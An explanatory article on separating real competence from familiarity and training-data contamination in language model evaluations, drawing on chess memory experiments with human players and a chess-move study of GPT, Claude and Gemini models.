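# Telling competence from familiarity in language model evaluations

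## Stating what the test is meant to show

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what these models can do. The scores are hard to interpret because the training text includes much of the public web, which contains many benchmark questions and far more that resemble them. A model may therefore answer correctly because it can do the task, or because its training text included the same question or a similar one. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations mainly by changing familiar questions in controlled ways and comparing scores on the original and changed versions.

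In an old puzzle, a snail sits at the bottom of a 30-metre well. Each day it climbs 3 metres, and each night it slips back 2. On which day does it get out? A model that answers "day 28" is right, because the snail gains one metre every 24 hours, starts day 28 at 27 metres, and climbs the last 3 before it can slip again.

The model may have reached this answer by working out the climb, or by drawing on the many copies of this puzzle in books and on websites. In the second case, it may have stored either the answer, 28, or a recipe (subtract the last climb from the depth, divide by the daily gain, add one) that it applies to anything that looks like a snail in a well.

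A model's output rarely reveals that it recalled an answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model in November 2025, includes an exception. A question from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. The model mistakenly subtracted the empty set twice and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671. It instead answered 237, which is correct, though nothing in its working leads to that number.

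### Competence, familiarity and contamination

*Competence* is the ability to carry out a task's procedure correctly across its whole range, including unusual cases. A model competent at the snail puzzle can handle a well so shallow that the snail gets out on the first day, and a snail that slips further than it climbs and never gets out. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same idea to addition. A model that has learned a general algorithm is competent, even if no human adds that way, but a model that looks up sums in a giant memorised table is not, because it fails on sums outside the table.

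*Familiarity* is how closely a test item resembles material in the model's training data, whether or not that exact item appeared there. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, produced positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any that appear in a database of master games. They still counted the rest as partly familiar, because the pawns and the balance of material look much as they do in known games. To produce less familiar positions, they had to place pieces on random squares.

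*Contamination* is a narrower term for the presence of the test items themselves, or their answers, in the training data. Developers try to remove it, mostly by matching strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open models, reports that their developers searched the training data for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurs in a benchmark item. It notes that this search misses paraphrased or translated items. Anthropic used looser matching as well for Claude Opus 4.5, but afterwards still found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

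A training item can teach the solution to a test item without being a copy of it, so better filters for copies would not solve the problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such items semantic duplicates. These duplicates have the same logical structure as a test item but different wording, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the model Olmo 3 contained an ordinary helper function that does the same job in different code. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of the much larger earlier part. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in a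 CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. They then ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

How much does this matter for scores? In one experiment the same team trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, whose items had no duplicates in the training set. Training on text that was merely close in topic did almost nothing. In a second experiment they mixed in four duplicates of each chosen item per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. That raised accuracy on the untouched half by 10 to 11 points over clean training, in Olmo 3 and in two Qwen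 models of similar size. (The duplicates still made up 5% of the mix, since 125 items had duplicates at once.)

The results varied more than this suggests. On a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped and sometimes hurt. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on a separate coding benchmark as well, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real gain in skill. The models were also small, so the effect may not be the same size in the largest ones. But the MuSR result shows that a developer can delete every copy of a test and still leave the model highly familiar with its items.

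A test can also be contaminated without much effect on the score. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation, where the model has stored the item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes the answer. Anthropic found a likely case of memorisation without much exploitation while testing Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Most of the question-and-answer pairs of CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark on reading scientific charts, were in the training data. Testers altered 100 items so that the answers changed, for instance by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. The altered items may have been slightly easier, which would hide a small effect of contamination, but a large effect seems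 unlikely given this result.

### An ability that a test fails to bring out

A test records *performance*, what a system does on a particular occasion and under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated performance from competence in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines. People who know English grammar still get lost in long nested sentences because the sentences exceed their working memory. Babies drop their toys because they lack control of their hands. They still seem to know something about gravity, since they stare longer when psychologists show them an object that floats without support, as if it surprised them.

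Performance on a test can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats and passes, and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. They think researchers testing language models guard against the first error and neglect the second. They cite an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank. A model asked which of two sentences is better English may choose the wrong one, even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The explicit question adds a *side demand*, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a model has a capacity.

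Another hidden limit is *reasoning effort*, how much step-by-step work a model may do before it answers. The same model can fail a problem when it must answer at once and solve it when it may write out its steps. Because a stored answer needs no working, a tight limit can lower the model's score on the unfamiliar version of a problem without affecting its score on the familiar one. The resulting gap looks like a lack of competence even though the tester's limit caused it.

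### Five ways to change a problem

The *default version* of a problem is the form most common in text, and a *variant* is an item that a tester makes from it by a controlled change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) offer a notation that helps distinguish these changes. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions under which the task takes place. In the snail puzzle, x is the depth, the climb and the slip, while w includes the fact that one night follows each day, which the puzzle leaves out because it is so obvious.

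- Surface change (new wording, same x and w): "A beetle sits at the foot of a 30-metre shaft. It gains 3 metres by day and loses 2 by night."
- New numbers (new x): "The well is 20 metres deep. The snail climbs 5 metres each day and slips back 4 each night."
- Changed rule (new w): "The well is on a planet where night falls only after every second day."
- Familiar solution made wrong: "Each day the snail climbs 3 metres, and each night it sleeps for 2 hours."
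- Wholly new problem: "A snail starts at the rim of a 30-metre well and goes down 2 metres each day. The water below is 4 metres deep and rises 1 metre each night. On which day does the snail reach the water?"

The sleeping snail problem formally changes only one input, setting the slip to zero. It deserves separate treatment because its wording is so close to the original that it is easy to apply the usual solution and subtract a 2 that no longer has anything to do with height. On the planet with fewer nights, the usual reasoning still works once it includes the new rule, with the snail climbing 6 metres and slipping 2 every two days. The problem with water in the well resembles textbook problems about two things that approach each other. A tester who writes a new problem can make it much less familiar, but probably not completely unfamiliar.

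The table gives the answer that each explanation predicts.

| Version | Recall of the answer | Recall of a method | General competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default version | 28, right | 28, right | 28, right |
| Surface change | 28, right if the model still connects the new wording with the old puzzle | 28, right under the same condition | 28, right |
| New numbers | 28, wrong | 16, right | 16, right |
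| Changed rule | 28, wrong | 28, wrong | 14, right |
| Familiar solution made wrong | 28, wrong | 28, wrong | 10, right |
| Wholly new problem | A guess | Wrong, unless some other stored method fits | 9, right |

Changing a problem's numbers can reveal that a model has memorized the answer, but a model that has only memorized the method can still pass. Distinguishing a memorized method from general competence requires changing a rule or using a problem that misleadingly resembles a familiar one. Surface changes mainly show whether success depends on particular words. Wrong answers can also indicate how a model failed. A model that answers 28 for the sleeping snail has very probably followed the old solution, whereas 11 would suggest a counting mistake.

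The right-hand column assumes that nothing gets in the way of the ability. Wu and colleagues make the main condition explicit: a drop counts as evidence of dependence on the default only if both versions are about equally hard. The model must also have taken in the new rule. A tester can check this with an easy question, such as how many nights pass on the strange planet between the start of day 1 and the start of day 5. (Two.)

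### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Wu and colleagues call a task with a changed rule a *counterfactual task*, and their best-known example is addition in base 9. The term means only that the conditions differ from the default. The conditions may be possible, and the model may have seen them before, as is true of base 9.

In research on causes, "counterfactual" refers to a different kind of question. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, ties counterfactual causality to the question "What if I had done ... ?", which asks whether a different action would have changed the outcome. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark in which a model receives a hypothetical premise and must explain in free text what would have followed from it, over many steps. For the snail in the well, such a question might be "The snail got out on day 28. Would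 it have got out sooner if someone had lined the well with rough stone?" A good reply depends on knowing how snails grip and why they slip. The question about the planet with fewer nights requires only the usual calculation under a stated rule, and it has one correct answer. A low score on WhatIfBench is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised the default version of a problem. In what follows, "counterfactual" always means a changed rule.

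### How much of the score depends on familiarity

The three columns of the table describe pure cases, and actual models mix them. In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 and found that they did worse when the rules were changed, but mostly still better than chance. Models that did better on the default versions mostly did better on the variants too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

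A model can even reason and recite within one answer. While screening Claude Mythos Preview's results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Anthropic found an attempt in which the model derived, built and tested its own solution. At the end it seemed to remember the official repair, and its final version reproduced that repair's exact helper functions, so there is no good answer to whether it was reasoning or reciting.

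It is useful to ask how much of a score depends on familiarity. If a model gets 90% of default versions right and 70% of equally hard variants, about 20 points depend on whatever the change removed. The other 70 may reflect competence, or familiarity that the change did not remove. To find out, evaluators can test the model on variants with stronger changes.

Recall is hard to separate from reasoning even in a test designed to measure recall. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and Anthropic knew that some of its answers had leaked online. To estimate the effect, testers ran Claude Mythos Preview without web search and with its separate reasoning stage switched off, and it still got 24.0% right. But some of the correct replies were long, and in them the model used what it knew to narrow down the options instead of recalling an answer. Among short replies only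 15.1% were correct. Anthropic treats that figure as the better upper bound on memorised answers, though it does not cover memorised methods. With search and full reasoning the model scored 86.9%, so memorised answers can account for only a modest part of that score.

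## What experiments on chess players teach about test design

Psychologists tried to separate skill from memory long before anyone tested a language model, and much of their work used chess. A master who finds a good move may have calculated it or may have remembered what people play in similar positions. Chess suits this research because tournament players already have an independent measure of skill, the *Elo rating*, which is calculated from their wins, draws and losses against other rated players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. Masters are rated about 2,200 or higher. Class A, an American category for strong club players, covers ratings from 1,800 to 1,999.

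### Remembering real and random positions

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the study that started this line of research. He compared how players of different strengths chose a move and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time on bad ones.

A memory test separated the players much more clearly. De Groot took positions from master games that his players did not know, showed each for 2 to 15 seconds, and asked the players to rebuild it on another board (Gobet, 1998, *Expert Memory*). His grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after looking for five seconds or less. His weakest player, who was about Class A strength, barely managed 50%.

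Strong players might rebuild chess positions well simply because they have good memories. To check, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, added random boards, made by moving the pieces of a real position to random squares. They tested only three people: a master, a Class A player and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it. From real middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed an average of 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. On the random boards, the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

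The random boards had the same pieces as real ones, and the players saw them for the same time, so a master with a better general memory should still have recalled more. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had the same small short-term memory as everyone else but filled it with larger units, which they called *chunks*. A chunk is a group of pieces, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it, that an expert has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one thing. Someone who can hold five items in mind will remember five pieces if each item is a single piece, and 20 to 25 if each is a group of four or five. Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

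Chase and Simon identified chunks by timing how players placed pieces. They counted successive pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk, and the largest chunks had six or seven pieces. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) points out that the players were picking up real chess pieces, and a hand can hold only so many. When players rebuilt positions on a computer screen instead, the chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces. If hand capacity explains the difference, the physical demands of the original task reduced the measured chunk size most for the best players. However, Chase and Simon had also worried that picking up pieces might distort the timing. They got the same results when players named the pieces aloud or wrote them down, so hand capacity may not be the whole explanation.

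*Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) also found evidence for chunks, in a larger study with a different method. Participants rebuilt the same position several times, and pieces counted as a chunk if they were recalled together each time, however long the pauses. The study compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. On real positions, the two groups differed on nearly every measure of chunks, and among the rated players, the largest chunk tended to be bigger for those with higher ratings.

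In Chase and Simon's experiment, the master scored 62% on the first set of real middle-game positions. Some of these came from games between weaker players or were taken midway through an exchange of pieces, and he complained that some looked "unreasonable". On nine new positions from master games, with no exchange under way, he scored 81%, and the other two players each gained 15 points. Both sets came from real games, so a tester could have labelled either one "familiar" and reported quite different scores depending on the choice.

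The master also recognised four of the nine new positions as coming from games he knew. He scored 83% on those four and 79% on the other five. One player and nine positions are weak evidence, but the result fits the distinction between contamination and familiarity. Having seen the exact position before added little for a player who already knew many similar ones.

### The advantage that small studies missed

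Stronger chess players tend to recall more pieces than weaker ones even from random boards, though textbooks took this work to show that experts lose their whole advantage once the material is random. Gobet and Simon (1996) corrected that reading in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. They collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for 3 to 10 seconds, and the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would turn up about once in 600 tries. The one exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master placed two pieces correctly and the beginner three.

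Many researchers had reported no difference on random positions because the effect is small and many of the experiments had few players. Seven of the 13 had ten or fewer. Gobet and Simon estimated the effect at roughly one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. Most of the experiments could not reliably detect a one-piece effect, so most found no statistically significant difference, and readers took that to mean there was none.

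The same pattern appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples totaling 903 people, including musicians shown shuffled notes and programmers shown programs with the lines out of order. The average correlation between expertise and recall of random material was .41. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and when Sala and Gobet corrected for this, the estimate fell to .29. Experts did better in 49 of a wider set of 55 experiments, many of which reported only the direction of the result.

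Musicians had by far the largest advantage, with a correlation of .69. Sala and Gobet suspect this is because the musical material was less random. In several music experiments, people saw only five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, whereas a random chess position has 20 or more pieces on 64 squares. With so few possible arrangements, a random one is more likely to resemble something a musician knows. A tester who scrambles an item should therefore check how much of the familiar structure remains.

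Psychologists disagree about why stronger players still recall random boards better. According to chunk theories, a few small, familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, turn up by chance on any random board, and a player who knows more chunks will spot more of them. Vicente and Wang (1998) proposed that experts do better only when the material follows regularities they know and can use. The usual random boards keep the pieces of a real game, including exactly one king on each side, so they predicted that experts would lose their advantage if chance also decided which pieces were on the board. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, ran that experiment with 36 players. Recall still rose with rating (r = .34), almost as much as on ordinary shuffled boards (r = .36), though much less than on real positions (r = .68). This favours the chunk theories, at least for chess. Simon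 and Gobet, in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, trace part of the dispute to a broader disagreement over whether psychologists should concentrate on describing performance or on the processes that produce it.

The scores in Gobet and Waters' experiment also show that looking only at the size of a drop can be misleading. The table gives the average share of pieces each group placed correctly after five seconds.

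| Group | Real positions | Same pieces, shuffled | Random pieces on random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Moderate to strong club players (10) | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Weak club players (7) | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

The grandmasters' scores fell 65 points from real to shuffled positions, while the weak club players' scores fell 28, yet the grandmasters still did best on the shuffled boards. Their scores fell the most because they had the most familiar knowledge to lose. Ranking the players by how little their scores dropped would therefore put the grandmasters last. A strong language model's score may likewise fall further than a weak one's when a tester changes the problems, and still be higher on the changed version. Evaluators should therefore report both scores, not just the difference.

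The grandmasters' advantage over the weak club players also shrinks much more when measured as a difference than as a ratio. Shuffling the boards cut their lead from 44 points to 6, but the ratio of the scores fell from 2.1 to 1.5, so the grandmasters still remembered 50% more.

### Choosing a move on a random board

None of the participants in these experiments had to play chess. A grandmaster who remembers 18% of a shuffled board may still know how to play from it, but a recall score cannot show whether they do. Holding and Reynolds tested this directly in *Recall or evaluation of chess positions as determinants of chess skill* (1982).

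In one experiment, 24 chess players, from novices to experts, saw random positions for eight seconds each. They first tried to rebuild each position from memory, then had much longer to choose a move in it, which the experimenters graded. Skill correlated with success at finding the best move but not with recall.

The design works because the recall score is also a check on familiarity. If the stronger players had seen many more familiar patterns on these boards, they should have remembered more pieces. They had no detectable advantage in recall, yet they still chose better moves. They were probably using abilities that also work on unfamiliar boards, such as calculating what follows from a move and judging the resulting position. A researcher who ran only the recall test would have concluded that random boards make experts and novices equal.

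One weakness of the experiment is that Holding and Reynolds graded the moves themselves. They had no record of good play to compare the moves with, because masters do not play from random positions. If the graders preferred the kind of move that strong players like, the correlation would come out too high. A researcher repeating the experiment today could use a chess program to grade the moves.

A more serious problem is that the recall test measured what players took in during eight seconds, but they chose their moves after thinking for a long time and may have noticed many more patterns by then. There is some evidence for this from Lories, who, according to Gobet and Simon's 1996 review, showed Holding and Reynolds' positions to players for a full minute and found that this time the stronger players did remember more. Gobet and Simon also call the positions "semi-random", so some ordinary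 chess structure may have been left in them.

Holding used the result to argue against the chunk theory, and Gobet and Simon replied in 1998 that he had misread the theory. On their account, a player recognises a pattern that suggests a move, then imagines the position after that move and looks for patterns there too. A memory test on the position on the board cannot measure patterns that appear only three moves later. The objection seems fair, since a few sensible moves could turn a random board into something more familiar. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can always suppose that the useful patterns appeared in positions the player imagined.

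The null result for recall is also statistically weak. With 24 players, even a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.4 to .4, a range that includes Sala and Gobet's corrected estimate of .29. The result for move choice does not have this problem, because the small sample did show a correlation. Holding and Reynolds therefore give good evidence that chess skill carries over to unfamiliar positions, but much weaker evidence that familiar patterns contribute nothing to it.

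### Comparing players with themselves

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, estimated how much familiarity contributes to performance by testing the same chess players on more and less familiar material. Serious players specialise in certain openings, the standard sequences of first moves, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position. The researchers asked expert players of similar general strength, who specialised in different openings, to recall positions and solve problems, some from their own openings and some from others.

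In their own openings the players performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. If ratings follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the middle of a group to about the 84th percentile. The advantage appeared in problem solving as well as recall, so familiarity was improving the chess and not just the memory for it. (It can also do harm: in the experiments of *Inflexibility of experts*, a familiar solution kept chess players from finding a better one.)

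The players also considered fewer moves and looked further ahead in their own openings than in other openings. A language model may likewise have to try several approaches on an unfamiliar problem, which is one more reason not to limit its reasoning effort too tightly.

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that knowledge of a particular area is more important than general strategies in determining how an expert tackles a problem. This conclusion and Holding and Reynolds's result can both be true because the experiments varied different things. Holding and Reynolds found that stronger players chose better moves when players of very different strength faced equally strange boards. Bilalić and colleagues compared players of similar strength on familiar and less familiar positions, and familiarity made a large difference. The less familiar positions were still ordinary chess, so the difference of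 one standard deviation measures the step from very familiar to fairly familiar positions, and the step to a random board could be larger.

### Using these designs with language models

Language model evaluators use a similar recall task when they give a model the first half of a benchmark question and see whether it can complete the text. This shows at most whether the model has stored that particular question. To measure an ability, evaluators need to test it on unfamiliar items and use recall only to check how familiar the items are.

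Recall goes along with skill, but a test should measure the two separately. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study of 51 university students who had been learning chess for between six months and two years. Their recall of real positions predicted their ratings better than tests of planning, mental flexibility or working memory did. But recall accounted for only 35% of the variation in ratings, and the ratings were themselves estimated from just ten puzzles. The Amsterdam Chess Test, introduced in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (2005), is a better example. It has separate tasks for choosing a move and for recalling positions, and its designers checked the tasks against Elo ratings.

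A model's drop in score is hard to interpret without other models to compare it with. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on familiar items. If they score 40%, 55% and 70% on unfamiliar ones, each has lost 20 points, but the differences between them remain and probably reflect competence. If all three score 40%, the earlier differences probably came from familiarity, unless the new items were too hard for all of them.

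This comparison is easier in chess because Elo ratings come from games against opponents, not from a fixed list of questions that a player could have seen. Rankings of language models often come from benchmarks, so they may partly reflect the familiarity that the evaluator is trying to measure. An evaluator who wants to compare models across skill levels should therefore rank them by something else, such as their results on tasks written after the models' training ended.

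Unfamiliar items may also happen to be harder, and the experiment on openings suggests a way to deal with this. When two players specialise in different openings, the same position is familiar to one and less familiar to the other. If one opening leads to harder problems, both players face them, and the difference in difficulty cancels out. An evaluator could do the same with two copies of an open model by training one on material close to task A and the other on material close to task B, then testing both on both tasks. The tasks would have to be quite different. Two halves of one benchmark would be too similar, given how far the gains spread in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

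Evaluators should also look for mundane explanations of a difference. Gobet and Waters considered that the stronger players in their experiment might have had better visual memories in general, handled the computer mouse better, tried harder or guessed more often, and they measured all four. Visual memory did not predict recall of the fully random boards. The stronger players were no better with the mouse, reported trying slightly less hard and placed about as many pieces wrongly as the others. With a language model, evaluators might check whether it can read the format of the changed items, whether it ran out of tokens while reasoning, and how often a guess would be right.

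A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. If the true correlation between rating and recall of random boards is .29, a study of 24 players has only about a one in four chance of detecting it, and would need about 90 players for a four in five chance. The number of items similarly limits a language model test. With 50 familiar items and 50 unfamiliar ones, a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance, so an evaluator who reports "no significant drop" on a test of that size has not shown that familiarity made no difference. Gobet and Simon found the effect in chess by counting how often the stronger group recalled more across many small experiments. Evaluators can do the same with many small tests, as long as they do not count several models trained on much the same text as independent evidence.

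## Ordering test items from familiar to unfamiliar

Most of the chess experiments compared two kinds of board, real and random. That comparison can show that performance falls, but not how early the fall begins. A *familiarity gradient* is a set of items from one task, ordered from very common to very unusual, with the same rules and scoring throughout. A simple gradient could consist of items that ask for the weekday of a date. Many web pages mention that 4 July 1776 was a Thursday, few give the weekday of 11 March 1683, and probably none gives that of 9 October 7316. The same short calculation works for all three dates, so a model that can do it should perform about equally well on each.

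To order test items by familiarity, a tester needs to know roughly how often each one appeared in the model's training data, but the companies that make the strongest models keep that data secret. Pleiss and colleagues worked around this problem in chess by estimating familiarity from a public record of games.

### Building the levels

The Lichess Masters database records more than 2.7 million master games played since 1952. A position that occurs often there probably also occurs in chess books, forums and other game collections, so it probably appears many times in a language model's training data.

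Pleiss and colleagues began with a pilot study to find out where this coverage ends. They used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to generate 50 games of good moves, and looked up every position in the database. Games typically left the database after about nine moves, and the missing positions had about 20 pieces on average. These two numbers shaped the test sets, which have 500 positions each:

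1. **Common positions.** Starting from the initial position, they followed every continuation that occurs in at least 1,000 master games until they had 500 positions.
2. **Positions from random moves.** These came from ten random legal moves for each side, as described earlier.
3. **Positions from random placement.** They put a king and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They made pawns rarer than in a real game, because pawn formations carry much of what players recognise. They dropped boards that break the rules, boards where the game is already over, and any board in the database.

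Nobody outside the companies can check that a model saw the first set often and the third set never. Pleiss and colleagues argue that sorting mistakes would make the gap look smaller, because a model would do better on any random boards it had trained on and worse on any common ones it had missed. That seems right about sorting mistakes, but the sets also differ in difficulty, which the argument does not address.

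### Scoring a move

Each model received the position as a *FEN string*, a line of letters and digits that lists the pieces row by row, and had to name the strongest move. Stockfish then evaluated the position before and after the move. *Centipawn loss* is the value the move threw away, in hundredths of a pawn:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

Both values are from the point of view of the player who moves. If Stockfish puts that player 120 points ahead before the move and 40 points ahead after it, the loss is 80. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. The cap of 1,000 is a little more than the value of a queen. An illegal move also counts as a loss of 1,000, on the grounds that it forfeits the game.

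The baseline is a program that picks legal moves at random. On common positions it loses only about 100 points per move, because a game is hard to ruin in the first few moves. When the pieces are placed at random, they attack each other all over the board, and the program loses roughly 500 points per move. A model would therefore lose more on random boards than on common positions even if familiarity made no difference.

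The random baseline player chooses from a list of legal moves, so it never incurs the penalty for an illegal one. With illegal moves counted, every GPT model that answered without much reasoning did worse than random play, except GPT-5 on common positions.

### Results by model and reasoning effort

Pleiss and colleagues tested the GPT models between August and October 2025. The table gives the average loss per move, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

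| Model | Common | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

Every model did best on common positions and worst on boards with randomly placed pieces. Much of the decline appeared even on positions that still look like the opening of a game, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning went from 3% illegal moves to 21%.

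On common positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made fewer than a quarter as many illegal moves as GPT-4o, but on random placement it made about as many. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that newer models improve slowly where familiar patterns are scarce. However, both models had little or no chance to reason before answering. Letting GPT-5 reason reduced its illegal moves on random placement from 65.0% to 12.4%, a far larger change than any between model generations.

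In March 2026 Pleiss and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, again to compare with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and found the same gradient. Claude's illegal-move rates were 2.2% on common boards, 17.0% on boards from random moves and 72.0% on randomly placed boards, but a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply affected these results. Claude reached the limit on 200 of the 500 randomly placed boards, one of the boards from random moves and none of the common ones. All of the cut-off replies started with written-out reasoning, although the prompt asked only for a move and a short justification in a fixed format. Pleiss and colleagues scored a reply with no legal move as a failure because the model had not followed the format. Without the cut-off replies, the rate on randomly placed boards is 54.3%, which is still a steep rise, but part of the original 72.0% reflects Claude's failure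 to keep its answers short.

### Illegal moves and checks

Pleiss and colleagues trust the illegal-move rates more than the centipawn losses. Anyone might need longer to find a good move on a strange board, and might choose a worse one when short of time. But the rules are the same on every board and applying them takes no strategic judgement, so someone who knows them should become slower on a strange board without breaking them more often. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to spot checks, with the pieces shown as either the usual symbols or letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups still made errors less than 1% of the time.

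This argument is fairly good, but it assumes that finding a legal move is equally hard at every level. A player whose king is under attack, or *in check*, must respond to the attack immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. The player to move is in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions, 3.4% of those from random moves and 0.4% of the common ones. In one of the randomly placed positions, White is in check and should move the king. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, but both moves left the king under attack. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning found a legal move, but it was the same losing move that the random player picked.

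Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on boards with randomly placed pieces, depending on the model. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the illegal-move rate was 21.9% on boards in check and 0.9% on the others. So it followed the rules almost perfectly on very unfamiliar boards, except that it often mishandled checks. This is a gap in competence, since a competent player answers checks, but it is much narrower than a general failure to apply the rules.

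The weaker models' illegal-move rates rose even among positions without a check. GPT-4o's rate, for example, went from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random placement. A better evaluation would keep the share of positions with a check the same at every level of familiarity, or at least report results separately for positions with and without a check.

### Ratio or difference

Pleiss and colleagues define the *generalization gap* as a ratio, the loss on unfamiliar positions divided by the loss on familiar ones. They also report that reasoning brings a smaller relative benefit per token where familiar patterns are scarce. On their measure, reasoning makes GPT-5's gap wider. But it makes the gap narrower on most other reasonable measures, as the same results show:

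| Gap between random placement and common positions | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, moderate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of losses | 15 | 31 | Wider |
| Difference in losses | 783 | 278 | Narrower |
| Ratio of losses, legal moves only | 20 | 20 | None |
| Difference in illegal-move rates | 62 points | 12 points | Narrower |
| Legal moves on random placement, as a share of those on common positions | 36% | 88% | Narrower |

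The ratio of losses doubles partly because average losses are capped at 1,000 points. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 56 points on common positions, so its ratio could not have been higher than 18. The ratio was already close to that limit, so even much worse play could hardly have raised it. With moderate reasoning, the loss on common positions fell to 9 points, which raised the highest possible ratio to more than 100.

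A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. The table uses moves written as a start square and an end square, but the models also gave each move in standard chess notation. With that notation, the losses go from about 846 against 52 on common positions with minimal reasoning to about 299 against 12 with moderate reasoning. The difference again falls, from about 795 to 287, but the ratio rises only from 16 to 25. The final ratio is 25 with standard notation and 31 in the table mostly because the loss on common positions is 12 points instead of 9, which makes no practical difference in chess.

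Even the ratio of 20 for legal moves largely reflects harder positions. The random player itself loses about five times as much on random placement as on common positions, so only a factor of about four remains for familiarity and everything else. (This comparison is rough, because with minimal reasoning it leaves out the 65% of random boards where GPT-5 found no legal move, and those were probably the hardest ones.)

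The original claim is partly right, since reasoning helped GPT-5 proportionally less on the strangest boards. It removed 83% of the model's loss on common positions, 84% on those from random moves and 66% on random placement. The claim about tokens depends more on the choice of measure. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a random one, so each token removed a much smaller percentage of the loss on random boards. But every 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 13 centipawns on common positions and 33 on random ones.

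The difference between scores on familiar and unfamiliar items is the better measure of how much worse a model will do on unusual cases, because it counts the extra errors. A ratio is useful for checking whether errors shrink at the same rate on both kinds of item, provided neither score is close to its floor or ceiling.

### Notation and the missing human players

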